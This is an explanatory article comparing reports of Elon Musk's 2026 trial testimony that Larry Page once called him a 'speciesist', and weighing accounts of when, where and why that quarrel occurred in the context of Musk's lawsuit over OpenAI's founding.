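# Elon Musk's testimony about his 2015 conversation with Larry Page

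## Musk, Page and the lawsuit over OpenAI

On 28 April 2026, Elon Musk told a federal jury in Oakland, California, that Google co-founder Larry Page had once called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about artificial intelligence (AI). Musk testified that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, exists because of that insult.

A speciesist gives one species' interests extra weight because of the species itself. In Musk's story, the speciesist favours humans over digital minds, which are possible future AI systems that think and perhaps feel, and so might matter morally. The word "speciesist" is rare enough that reporters spelled it differently. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) used "specieist", while *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (Reuters, 2026) used "speciesist", the usual spelling in philosophy.

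### Musk and Page in 2015

Musk placed the conversation in 2015, when he was running the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla, which had yet to have a profitable year. Page had founded Google with Sergey Brin in 1998 and was still its chief executive that summer. Higginbotham reported in *Google will become part of a collection of companies called Alphabet* (2015) that on 10 August, Page announced a new parent company, Alphabet, which he and Brin would run while Sundar Pichai took over Google. Page still oversaw Google as head of its parent company, and he and Pichai wrote to shareholders under their new titles in the *2015 Founders' Letter*.

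By 2015 the two men had been friends for more than a decade, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the race to build AI (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Musk liked to joke that he sometimes crashed on Page's sofa after a night of video games. "He's kind of homeless, which I think is sort of funny," Page told Musk's biographer Ashlee Vance (quoted in Thier, 2023, *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*). Musk would email to ask whether he could stay the night. In 2014 Page said in a public interview that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to reach Mars as a backup for humanity. Fortune magazine put the pair on a 2016 list of business leaders who were secretly best friends, but according to Musk, they were no longer speaking by then.

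### DeepMind and Google's lead

Google's greatest asset in AI was DeepMind, a London laboratory that the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis had founded with two colleagues in 2010. The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. Few people took this seriously at the time. Some of those who did already worried that AGI might be followed by superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task. The investor Peter Thiel and his fund made the first large investment, £1.4 million. Musk met Hassabis about two years later and soon invested too, to be closer to the technology.

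DeepMind then built a system that learned to play classic Atari video games. Page saw a demonstration and wanted to buy the company. Facebook did too, and Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money, but he would not agree to their two conditions: no military use of their technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Google accepted both and bought DeepMind in 2014. Metz and colleagues put Google's offer at $650 million; Thier gives the price as $500 million. Musk made money on the sale but no longer had a stake in the laboratory.

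Google had been buying researchers too. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that could recognise flowers, dogs and cars with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to move to Beijing. They turned it down and held an auction for themselves, which Google won with a bid of $44 million against DeepMind, Microsoft and Baidu. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, left Google for OpenAI three years later.

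Musk told the jury that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This was an exaggeration, since he put Google's share of the talent at about three-quarters in a 2023 television interview, and Microsoft, Baidu and Facebook were also rich and had competed for Hinton and DeepMind. But Google had won both contests. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, which most researchers had expected to take another ten years.

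Musk was not the only OpenAI founder who saw Google as the company to beat. After months of discussion, the founders concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. The judge in Musk's lawsuit included this in the undisputed background of her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, on FindLaw.

### OpenAI

Musk, Sutskever, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman founded OpenAI in December 2015 with several other researchers. Altman was then running a start-up incubator; he is now OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman is its president. The founders set it up as a nonprofit, and its founding papers committed it to benefit the public and to "seek to open source technology", meaning to publish it for anyone to use. Musk and Altman were its co-chairs. Musk has since said its purpose was to be a second strong AI laboratory, so that Google would not control the technology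 alone.

Musk was one of OpenAI's largest early donors. He gave about $38 million in all, including quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office space, the last of it in September 2020.

By 2017 the founders believed that building AGI would cost far more than donations could cover. They discussed adding a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Musk wanted majority control, at least at first, and also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The others refused, and he resigned from the board in February 2018.

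In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn, and it moved all its staff and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July, another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Musk started a competing for-profit company, xAI, in 2023. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion at the end of March 2026.

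### The lawsuit

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He dropped that case and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The defendants were Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and Musk added Microsoft on 14 November. Neither Page nor Google was a party.

The case had narrowed to three claims by the time it went to trial. After a hearing in January 2026, the judge dismissed two of the claims against Microsoft but refused OpenAI's request for summary judgment. A court can grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, only when the two sides have no real dispute about the facts that matter. Musk dropped his fraud claims on 24 and 25 April, days before jury selection, according to AI Law Wiki.

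Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. Under California law, a charitable trust exists when a donor shows an intention to create one and hands over property for a specific charitable purpose. In her instructions to the jury, which Local News Matters described in *In the hands of humans*, the judge explained that giving a hospital money for research on a particular disease can create a trust, but giving money to the hospital in general cannot. Musk said that he had given his $38 million for the safe development of open-source AI for humanity's benefit, and that OpenAI's leaders had broken that purpose. OpenAI said that he had given general support. This dispute made the reasons for founding OpenAI relevant in court, which is why a jury heard about Musk's 2015 argument with his friend Larry Page eleven years later.

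Until the 1960s, a donor could not bring such a claim in California, because only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing, meaning no legal right to sue, and that he had in any case given up his interest in the money by sending it through intermediary charitable funds. The judge rejected both arguments in the order on FindLaw. She held that a donor has a special interest in how a charity uses a restricted gift, and that giving through an intermediary does not remove that interest.

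The second claim, unjust enrichment, was that the defendants had received a benefit at Musk's expense and unfairly kept it. The third applied only to Microsoft, which Musk accused of aiding and abetting the breach of trust.

Each claim also had a statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing it. The period starts when the person suing knows, or should know, of the claim. Counting back from the filing dates gives a cut-off date for each claim. If Musk knew or should have known of a claim before its cut-off date, he sued too late.

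| Claim | Against | Time limit | Cut-off date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit conversion, remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and remove both Altman and Brockman from their posts at the for-profit company. He also sought about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, and in April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm instead of to him.

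OpenAI answered that Musk had himself agreed in 2017 to a for-profit company, had left when the other founders would not let him control it, and was now suing as a competitor. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, later summarised the company's defence for The American Lawyer (2026), saying that it was a responsible partner, knew of no conditions on Musk's gifts, and became involved only after he left.

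### The trial

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal trial court for northern California presided. Steven Molo led Musk's legal team, and William Savitt led the team for Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers scheduled jury selection for 27 April, followed by sessions from Monday to Thursday, 8:30 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. Musk and the OpenAI defendants each had 24 hours to present their case, and Microsoft had eight.

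The jury of six women and three men was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow its verdict, though she had said she probably would. The jurors were to decide only whether Musk had proved his claims and brought them in time. The judge alone would have decided any remedy, in a second phase.

Musk was the first witness and testified for more than seven hours over three days, from 28 to 30 April. He told the story about Page on the first afternoon, during direct examination, the questioning by the side that called him. Savitt began cross-examining him for the opposing side the next day. Before the trial, lawyers had also questioned Musk under oath outside court, in a deposition. Either side could use the transcript at trial, for instance to confront him with an earlier answer.

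Courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The same statement can be admissible for another purpose, so the standard reply to a hearsay objection is "not offered for the truth", which Gonzalez Rogers gave as an example in her pretrial order. Musk could repeat Page's insult to explain what he did next, because that explanation does not depend on whether the insult was fair.

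The trial was open to the public, but only people who came to the courthouse could hear Musk testify about the conversation. Gonzalez Rogers banned recording in the courtroom, and the court's live audio stream did not begin until 4 May, after Musk had left the stand, according to its notice *Musk v. Altman trial*. His exact words therefore come from the court reporter's transcript and journalists' notes. About 15 journalists were in the courtroom on the first day, according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*.

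On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

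## What Musk told the jury

Musk's lawyers called him to the stand around noon on 28 April 2026. Steven Molo began by asking what the lawsuit was about. "It's not ok to steal a charity," Musk answered, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Molo then asked about his life and companies. Musk said that he had sold a video game for $500 at age 12, had moved from South Africa to Canada and then to the United States, and had once worked as a lumberjack. He called SpaceX "life insurance for life as we know it". He said the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis".

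Musk mentioned Page within the hour. At 12:52 p.m., Katie Baker, who wrote The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?*, posted an online list of his remarks that included Page's insult.

Musk was sometimes hard to follow. Baker described some of his delivery as "kinda-mumbling", and Courthouse News reported that the court reporter had to ask him to repeat a phrase about SpaceX. The journalists who covered his testimony agree on the outline of the story but differ on details, a few of which change what Page seems to have believed.

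### The exchange

Before recounting the conversation, Musk testified that he had had "extreme concerns about AI for a very long time" and that he became more intent on the problem after meetings with President Barack Obama and with Google did not address the risks, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. He said he met Obama in 2015. "I really just wanted to warn him about AI," he said, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He also said he had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone", until his brother told him it was a buzzkill and banned the subject at parties.

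Page was one of the people Musk talked to most. "We would talk for many hours about AI safety," Musk told the jury. He said that at some point it became clear to him that Page did not care enough about it.

Reuters and The Ringer printed the fullest versions of what came next, and the two match almost word for word. Musk asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk told him this was insane and crazy, and Page then called him a speciesist.

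The question was hypothetical, and Page neither wants nor expects humanity to die out in either version. Musk attributed to him the value judgement that a future with AI and without people could still be good. Musk quoted only one word as Page's own, "speciesist". The rest of Page's side is Musk's paraphrase, from memory, of a conversation roughly eleven years earlier.

Roytburg, writing for Fortune, reports a different exchange, in which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, Musk worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously, and Page replied with the accusation. This account omits the question about extinction and Page's answer to it. Both accounts could be true of one long conversation, but they describe different disagreements. In Roytburg's version, the two men disagree about how likely a disaster is. In the version from Reuters and The Ringer, Page grants human extinction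 for the sake of argument and is not troubled by it, so they disagree about whether it would be a disaster at all.

The Reuters and Ringer version is better evidence of what Musk said in court because it is a direct quotation, two outlets carry it, and Baker was in the courtroom. Roytburg paraphrases this part and writes that Musk "reportedly" told the jury about the dangers of AI, which suggests that the article drew at least partly on other people's accounts. Courthouse News and Axios also left out the question about extinction, so they reported that Page had insulted Musk without explaining what the two men had been arguing about.

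The reports also differ on the setting. Baker places the conversation at Page's home, and Roytburg places it at a meeting in 2015. Neither quotes Musk on this. Baker wrote that she recognised the story as "existing lore" about OpenAI, so she may have taken the detail of the house from a version published before the trial.

It is also unclear how many conversations Musk was describing. Courthouse News reported "conversations" with Page, while The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a single discussion. Musk's remark about talking for many hours suggests that the two friends had argued about this for a long time and that he remembered this exchange best.

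### What Page objected to

Musk told the jury that Page called him a speciesist, but reports differ on how he worded the reason. Reuters quoted him as saying it was "because I care about humans more than AI". The Ringer quoted "for being pro-human", and CNBC had the same phrase, according to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. WIRED's *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’* has "pro-humanity".

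Someone can be pro-human, in the sense of wanting humanity to survive and do well, without being a speciesist, because they may still think that digital minds would matter just as much. If Page used the word for anyone who was merely on humanity's side, he was misusing it, and the insult sounds absurd.

Reuters' wording, caring about humans more than AI, is closer to the usual meaning of speciesism because it ranks humans above AI. It still falls short of the definition, since a person might rank humans higher because present-day computers feel nothing, which is a judgement about feeling rather than species. But it at least describes a position Page could have argued against.

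Musk may well have used both phrases. Reuters marked cuts in its quotation, and Baker noticed that Musk told the anecdote about his brother twice that afternoon.

Several reporters also explained the word to their readers, adding details that are not in the quotations from Musk. Axios wrote that Musk cared more about humans than about "a potentially sentient AI", meaning one that might have feelings. Courthouse News and Roytburg both wrote of digital life-forms. Musk's quoted words, in these and the other reports, simply compare humans with AI. Jurors who knew AI mainly as a chatbot could easily have thought that Page was defending something like ChatGPT, when the philosophical argument is about machines that do not exist yet.

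### From the insult to OpenAI

Musk then concluded, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" Reuters and Roytburg give the same wording, apart from the spelling. WIRED quotes him as saying, "My perspective is [OpenAI] exists because Larry Page called me a speciesist." This version is more cautious because it presents the claim as Musk's view, leaving room for the other founders to have had their own reasons. Musk may have said both, or two reporters may have taken down one sentence differently.

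Other outlets paraphrased the claim, and some weakened it. In the table, Musk's words are in quotation marks, and the rest is the reporters' paraphrase.

| Report | What Page objected to | How this led to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters | "because I care about humans more than AI" | "The reason OpenAI exists" |
| Roytburg | Musk favoured humans over future digital life-forms | "The reason OpenAI exists" |
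| WIRED | "for being pro-humanity" | "My perspective is [OpenAI] exists because" of the insult |
| Courthouse News | Musk preferred humans to digital life-forms | OpenAI would not have existed without the insult |
| Axios | Musk cared more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI | OpenAI would not exist without the insult |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Musk put humanity's survival above AI's | OpenAI essentially came about because of the discussion |
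| Slashdot, quoting CNBC | "for being pro-human" | Musk got the idea after the argument |
| The Ringer | "for being pro-human" | Musk realised that Google must not keep its grip on AI |

In the top five rows, the insult itself is the cause. In the last three, the cause is what Musk learned from the argument, or the insult simply comes first in time. This weaker reading is easier to believe, and Musk's testimony supports it. He told the jury that Page did not care enough about AI safety and that "we had to have a counterpoint against Google", as Arab News quoted him. On that account, the insult mattered because it came from Page, who ran the company that Musk saw as far ahead in AI.

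Molo had also given the jury a motive unrelated to Page. In his opening statement that morning, he said that "the government was not stepping up" and that Musk "felt he had to do something". Musk's account of warning Obama is part of that explanation. So even Musk's own side presented the insult as one of several reasons.

After recounting the insult, Musk explained that he had wanted the new laboratory to be the opposite of Google, which was a business. "What would be the opposite of Google?" he asked, and answered, "An open-source nonprofit."

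This step helped Musk's lawsuit more than the insult did, because his main claim depended on his having given money for a specific charitable purpose. CNBC reported him as saying that he wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google. A second profit-making company could have been a counterweight, which only has to be strong and independent, but it could not have been the opposite of Google. Musk also made the point directly: "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to." He said he did not object to a small for-profit subsidiary "as long as the tail didn't wag the ...".

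Musk also linked the nonprofit form to safety. He testified that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios. By this argument, Page's attitude and Google's need for profit were parts of the same danger. The argument was awkward for Musk because he owns xAI, which he later acknowledged on the stand is a for-profit company.

### "Terminator", "Star Trek" and the smart child

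Musk told the story about Page as part of a longer warning about AI. Savitt had said in his opening statement that AI safety was not a priority for Musk, so Molo had good reason to let his client talk about it at length.

Musk said AI could cure diseases and make everyone prosperous, but could also kill everyone. "We don't want to have a 'Terminator' outcome," he said, referring to James Cameron's film about machines that try to exterminate humanity. He preferred a "Gene Roddenberry outcome", after the creator of "Star Trek", in which people explore space with the help of advanced computers.

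Reporters recorded that last phrase differently. Courthouse News has "it could also kill us all", and WIRED has "It could also kill all of us". Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) put "It could kill us all" in its headline. TechRadar's *‘The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation’* quotes a longer sentence, that "the biggest risk would be that AI kills us all", which may come from another moment in his testimony. Because the accounts differ even on this short phrase, the reported wording of the exchange with Page is probably approximate too. The substance is more reliable, because Reuters and The Ringer recorded the same four steps in the same order.

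Musk also compared a machine much smarter than humans to a "very smart child". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported him saying that "you can't control that child" when it grows up, but you can teach it values such as honesty and integrity.

The comparison to a child helps explain why Musk took Page's answer so seriously. If nobody can control a superintelligence once it exists, much depends on the values its makers give it beforehand. Page's company was the most likely to build one, and by Musk's account, Page had just said that he could accept a future without humans. That is close to the outcome Musk was calling "Terminator".

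### How the story came across

Courthouse News described Musk as monotone and without obvious emotion for most of the afternoon as Molo questioned him, and found him most animated when he recounted his conversations with Page. Musk remembered thinking "This is nuts" about Page's comment.

Baker was less impressed. She wrote that Musk told the story in such a "muddled, sudden way" that she might have missed the point if she had not already known it. She had expected him to be a confident witness, since he had brought the case and friendly questions from his own lawyer were his best chance to shape it. But he trailed off several times during his testimony, and he and Molo sometimes seemed to her like people meeting for the first time.

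The two impressions are compatible, since a witness can be both lively and hard to follow. Baker's is more worrying for Musk's side. The reporters could fill the gaps from memory, since this was what Axios called an "oft-told story". A juror hearing it for the first time had to work out from a few quick sentences who Page was, what a speciesist is, and why an insult between friends should lead to a charity. Baker wondered how clearly the nine jurors had followed it.

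Altman left the courtroom just before Musk took the stand and did not hear the testimony. When Molo asked Musk whether he could see Altman in the room, Musk said no. Brockman stayed and took notes on a small yellow pad.

### The deposition of September 2025

Musk had already testified under oath about Page in a video deposition, which Particle's *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides* dates to September 2025. The court released the transcript in late February 2026, two months before the trial. TechCrunch described the trial testimony as the first time Musk had told this story under oath, but that is true at most of the accusation.

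Musk said in the deposition that he had found his conversations with Page "alarming", and that Page did not seem to take AI safety seriously, according to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026). He also said that OpenAI was founded partly out of fear that Google would dominate AI. He had therefore told the core of this story under oath seven months before the jury heard it.

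Bizz Buzz's account mentions neither the word "speciesist" nor the question about human extinction. This is weak evidence that Musk left them out, because the article is a short summary, mostly about ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, with only two sentences on the founding of OpenAI. Only the full transcript can show whether Musk repeated the accusation in September 2025.

If he did leave it out, his explanation for founding OpenAI changed in an important way. In Bizz Buzz's summary, a general worry about Google was part of the reason, while at trial he gave a single insult as "the reason". In the deposition, Musk also acknowledged that he had overstated his donations to OpenAI. He had once put them at $100 million but gave a figure of about $44.8 million, still higher than the roughly $38 million that most trial coverage used. Donations can be checked against payment records, but the conversation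 with Page was private, so the best available check on Musk's memory of it is whether he and others described it the same way before the lawsuit.

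## When and where the conversation took place

Published accounts give three settings for the quarrel. Two are birthday parties for Musk in California's Napa Valley, in 2013 and 2015. The third is Page's house, with Musk as a guest.

The date matters to Musk's story. Google announced its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, and OpenAI was founded in December 2015. If Page called Musk a speciesist in the summer of 2013, Musk knew Page's views before Google bought DeepMind and took two and a half years to found a rival. If Page said it in July 2015, OpenAI came five months later, and the insult could have helped prompt its founding.

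### A party in the Napa Valley

The oldest of these accounts is by a guest, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). In *Life 3.0*, a book about the future of AI, he writes that he ran into Page on 18 July 2015 at a party in the Napa Valley given by Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley. Over dinner with their wives, Tegmark and Page discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page thought was a red herring.

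Page and Musk argued later that night by the pool, after cocktails. Tegmark describes a long debate that went on into the small hours as more and more people gathered to listen. Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos. He said the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. His main worry was that "AI paranoia" would delay this future or lead to a military takeover of AI that would go against Google's slogan, "Don't be evil".

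Musk kept pressing Page for details, such as why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Tegmark writes that Page "at times" accused Musk of being "specieist", which suggests that Page said it more than once that night.

Tegmark was not neutral, since his views on the risks of AI were closer to Musk's than to Page's. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on AI safety, and Musk had come to its conference in Puerto Rico that January. He also noticed that Page seemed outnumbered. But he writes warmly about Page and gives Page's case more space than Musk's. His book also came out while Musk was still on OpenAI's board, years before the lawsuit.

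Metz and colleagues spoke to two people who had been at the party, and their account matches Tegmark's on the main points. They describe a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday, for family and friends only, at a resort with cabins. After dinner, Musk and Page sat down near a fire pit beside the pool. Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, spoke in a whisper, and some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to listen.

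In this version, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines. He also said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and finally called Musk a "specieist". Many listeners were astonished, if amused, and left thinking they had heard another of the esoteric debates that break out at Silicon Valley parties.

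The two accounts differ slightly. Metz and colleagues put the argument on the first night of the party. Tegmark dates it to 18 July 2015, a Saturday, which would be the second night if the party ran from Friday to Sunday. Page uses the word "specieist" once, at the end, in the reporters' version, and repeatedly in Tegmark's. The reporters also mention a fire pit and talk of competing for resources, which Tegmark does not. These differences suggest that they did not simply retell his book. However, they do not name their two guests, and one may have been Tegmark, whose unusual spelling of "specieist" they share. The two accounts therefore rest on two or three witnesses.

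Gary Rivlin (2025), in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”*, an excerpt from his book *AI Valley*, also dates the argument to the summer of 2015. He names no witness and writes only that the two men "reportedly" stopped speaking because of it. Like the Times article, his short account contrasts elevating humanity with dooming it and includes the meeting with Altman "a few weeks later". It probably summarizes that article and so adds little evidence for the date.

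### The 2013 date

Walter Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), adapted from his biography of Musk, places the quarrel at "Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley". Musk argued that without safeguards, AI might replace humans and make them irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution.

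Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page considered this sentimental nonsense and asked why consciousness would be any less valuable in a machine, if a machine could have it too. He called Musk a "specist", and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

Isaacson does not say who told him this, but Musk is the most likely source. Musk had talked to him at length about AI for the book, and Isaacson quotes Musk's replies directly but paraphrases Page, except for the insult.

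The date matters in Isaacson's story because he uses the quarrel to explain what Musk did next. When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, the two spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis over Skype. Musk told him that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry".

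Other writers repeated the 2013 date. Thier did so in Fortune (2023) six days after Isaacson's article appeared, and so did Business Insider that November. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* quotes Musk's complaint, in which Page calls Musk a "specist" and Musk retorts, "Well yes, I am pro-human." In the complaint, this exchange comes before Google bought DeepMind. The spelling, the retort and the order of events match Isaacson's, so Musk's lawyers probably took the passage from the biography, and it should not count as a second source for 2013. Roytburg, who covered the trial for Fortune (2026), placed the conversation in 2015. If that is what Musk told the jury, he contradicted his own complaint.

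Isaacson's book provides the best evidence against 2013, because it places Musk's birthday party that year in Tarrytown, just north of New York City. The blogger Philip Greenspun (2023) quotes the book's description of the party, which was for Musk's forty-second birthday, in June. Riley rented an imitation castle and invited forty friends, and Musk damaged a disc in his neck when he wrestled and threw a 350-pound sumo wrestler. ComingSoon's *Why Does Elon Musk Have a Neck Scar?* reports the same party from the same book.

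Musk had three operations on that disc, so he had good reason to remember where he spent that birthday. He could have celebrated twice in 2013, once on each side of the country, but no other account mentions a second party.

Isaacson seems to have placed another event too early. As part of the sale of DeepMind, Page agreed to a safety council that included Musk. It met once, at SpaceX. According to Isaacson, Musk thought the council was worthless, so he began holding dinners about how to counter Google and then went to see Obama in May 2015. But Metz and colleagues, who talked to three people familiar with the meeting, date it to 14 August 2015. If they are right, it cannot have prompted Musk's visit to Obama three months earlier. Isaacson may have arranged this part of the book by theme, making the dates less accurate.

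### Page's house

Musk was vague about the setting when he told the story to Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April 2023. He said OpenAI exists because he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk to him late into the night about AI safety. According to Business Insider, he said Page wanted to build a "digital god". Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist* quotes him as saying that "at one point" he asked how they were going to make sure humanity was okay, and Page called him a speciesist.

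Carlson asked whether Page had really used that term. Musk said yes, "there were witnesses", and added that he "wasn't the only one there", according to The Christian Post. He did not name the witnesses.

The Christian Post linked Page's remark to the party in Tegmark's book. Listeners could reasonably have assumed that Page said it at home, since Musk had just placed their talks there, but an argument beside a pool at a party is more likely to have witnesses than a late-night talk between a host and his guest.

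Baker's mention of the house in The Ringer's report of the testimony may also come from the interview, unless Musk himself connected the house with the insult on the stand.

Musk's November 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman is less useful for establishing when and where the conversation took place. In the parts that Business Insider quoted, he talked about the end of the friendship and said he would like to be friends with Page again. Business Insider took the date and the birthday party setting from Isaacson.

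Since the trial, Musk has continued to explain why OpenAI was founded, though not always with this story. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed its creation to offset Google's near-total dominance of AI. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) summarises the interview without mentioning Page. In December 2026 a Chinese finance blogger, 历史的进城 (2026), posted a video of Musk looking back on the founding of OpenAI, with a caption that places the insult at a birthday party. The post gives no date or source for the clip, which may well be older than the trial.

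The table sets the accounts side by side, in the order in which they appeared.

| Account | Date of the quarrel | Place | Who was present | Basis | What Page is said to have argued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015 | By the pool at Musk's party, Napa Valley | Musk, Page, Tegmark and a growing crowd | Tegmark was there | Digital life is the desirable next step in evolution and will almost certainly turn out well |
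| Futurism and others on the Carlson interview, 2023 | – | Talks at Page's house; no place given for the insult | Musk, Page and unnamed witnesses | Musk | Musk was a speciesist for asking about humanity's safety |
| Isaacson, 2023 | 2013 | Musk's birthday party, Napa Valley | Musk and Page | Probably Musk | Consciousness in a machine would be just as valuable |
| Business Insider on the Fridman interview, 2023 | 2013 | Musk's birthday party | Musk and Page | Isaacson | As in Isaacson |
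| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | July 2015 | By a fire pit and pool at Musk's birthday party, Napa Valley | Musk, Page and some of the more than 30 guests | Interviews, including two guests | Humans will merge with machines, and the best intelligence will win |
| Rivlin, 2025 | Summer 2015 | – | Musk and Page | Probably the Times | AI could elevate humanity |
| The Ringer on the testimony, 2026 | 2015, according to Roytburg | Page's home | Musk and Page | Musk, under oath | Human extinction would be fine if AI survived |
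| 历史的进城, 2026 | – | A birthday party | Musk and Page | Caption to an undated video of Musk | Only the accusation |

Tegmark and the two guests interviewed by the Times are the only sources who heard the argument themselves and did not rely on Musk's account, though they were his guests and may have sympathised with him. They confirm that Musk and Page argued about AI for hours in front of other people in July 2015, that Page defended a future of digital life, and that Page called Musk a speciesist. The Times also reports that the insult was "the last straw", but those are Musk's own words from later. No guest is on record as having realised at the time that the argument would have consequences.

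### One quarrel or several

Most of the conflict between the accounts disappears if there was one public quarrel and Isaacson dated it to 2013 instead of 2015. Like the Times article, he describes a birthday party in the Napa Valley and the same insult, and like Tegmark's book, he describes Page appealing to evolution. If both dates are right, Musk must have held birthday parties in the Napa Valley in both years, and Page must have made much the same speech and the same accusation at each.

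Page and Musk do seem to have argued more than once, though. Isaacson writes that Musk brought up the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" when he stayed at Page's house, and that Page was dismissive. Musk told Carlson and the jury much the same. These talks probably started in 2012 or 2013, since Isaacson writes that Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after Hassabis had warned Musk about AI.

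If so, they could explain why Musk did not want Page to control AI at the end of 2013, more than a year and a half before the party in Napa. Page may also have called him a speciesist in private long before he did so in public. But this does not resolve the problem with Isaacson's date, because Isaacson describes a particular party in a particular place, and according to the book, Musk was in Tarrytown that June.

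It is harder to say whether Musk's memory has merged several of these conversations. By the time he testified, he had had the argument many times and had retold it as a story many times. He could naturally have attached an answer Page gave one night in Palo Alto to the insult by the pool. In that case, Page could have said everything Musk attributed to him, but over several conversations.

This explanation would account for the house in the testimony and for the question about extinction, which neither account from the party includes. It is nearly impossible to check, because nobody else is known to have heard the talks at the house. If the court reporter's transcript shows that Musk named the party, the explanation loses much of its support, and Baker probably added the house.

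Musk and Page most likely argued in private for two or three years before quarrelling publicly on or about 18 July 2015. If so, the insult came a few weeks before Musk's dinner with Altman at the Rosewood Hotel in Silicon Valley, where, according to Rivlin, the idea for OpenAI took shape. The insult also could not have turned Musk against Google's purchase of DeepMind, as his complaint implied it did.

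### How far Page went

The accounts also disagree about Page's views, which matters more than their disagreement about the date. The belief that humans and machines will merge is fairly common among Silicon Valley futurists, but it would be much more alarming if the head of the leading AI company would not mind every human dying.

In the Times version, Page mostly made predictions. He expected humans to merge with machines and the best of many competing intelligences to win. He did not dread this future, since he insisted that it should be pursued. But he was not obviously accepting the end of humanity, because the humans who merged would presumably live on in some form. It is also unclear what he meant by "the best", since the most capable intelligence might win a contest for resources without being the most valuable one.

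In Isaacson's account, Page claimed that consciousness in a machine would be worth as much as consciousness in a human. The claim applies only if machines become conscious, and it does not make humans expendable, just as parents who love their two children equally would still be devastated to lose one. But Page was replying to a warning about extinction, and he asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans. He may have meant that machines could replace humans without any real loss, which is a much stronger claim than equal value.

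Musk's testimony is the only account in which Page says outright that human extinction would be fine as long as AI survived. In Musk's telling, the AI did not have to be conscious, happy, or anything like a person.

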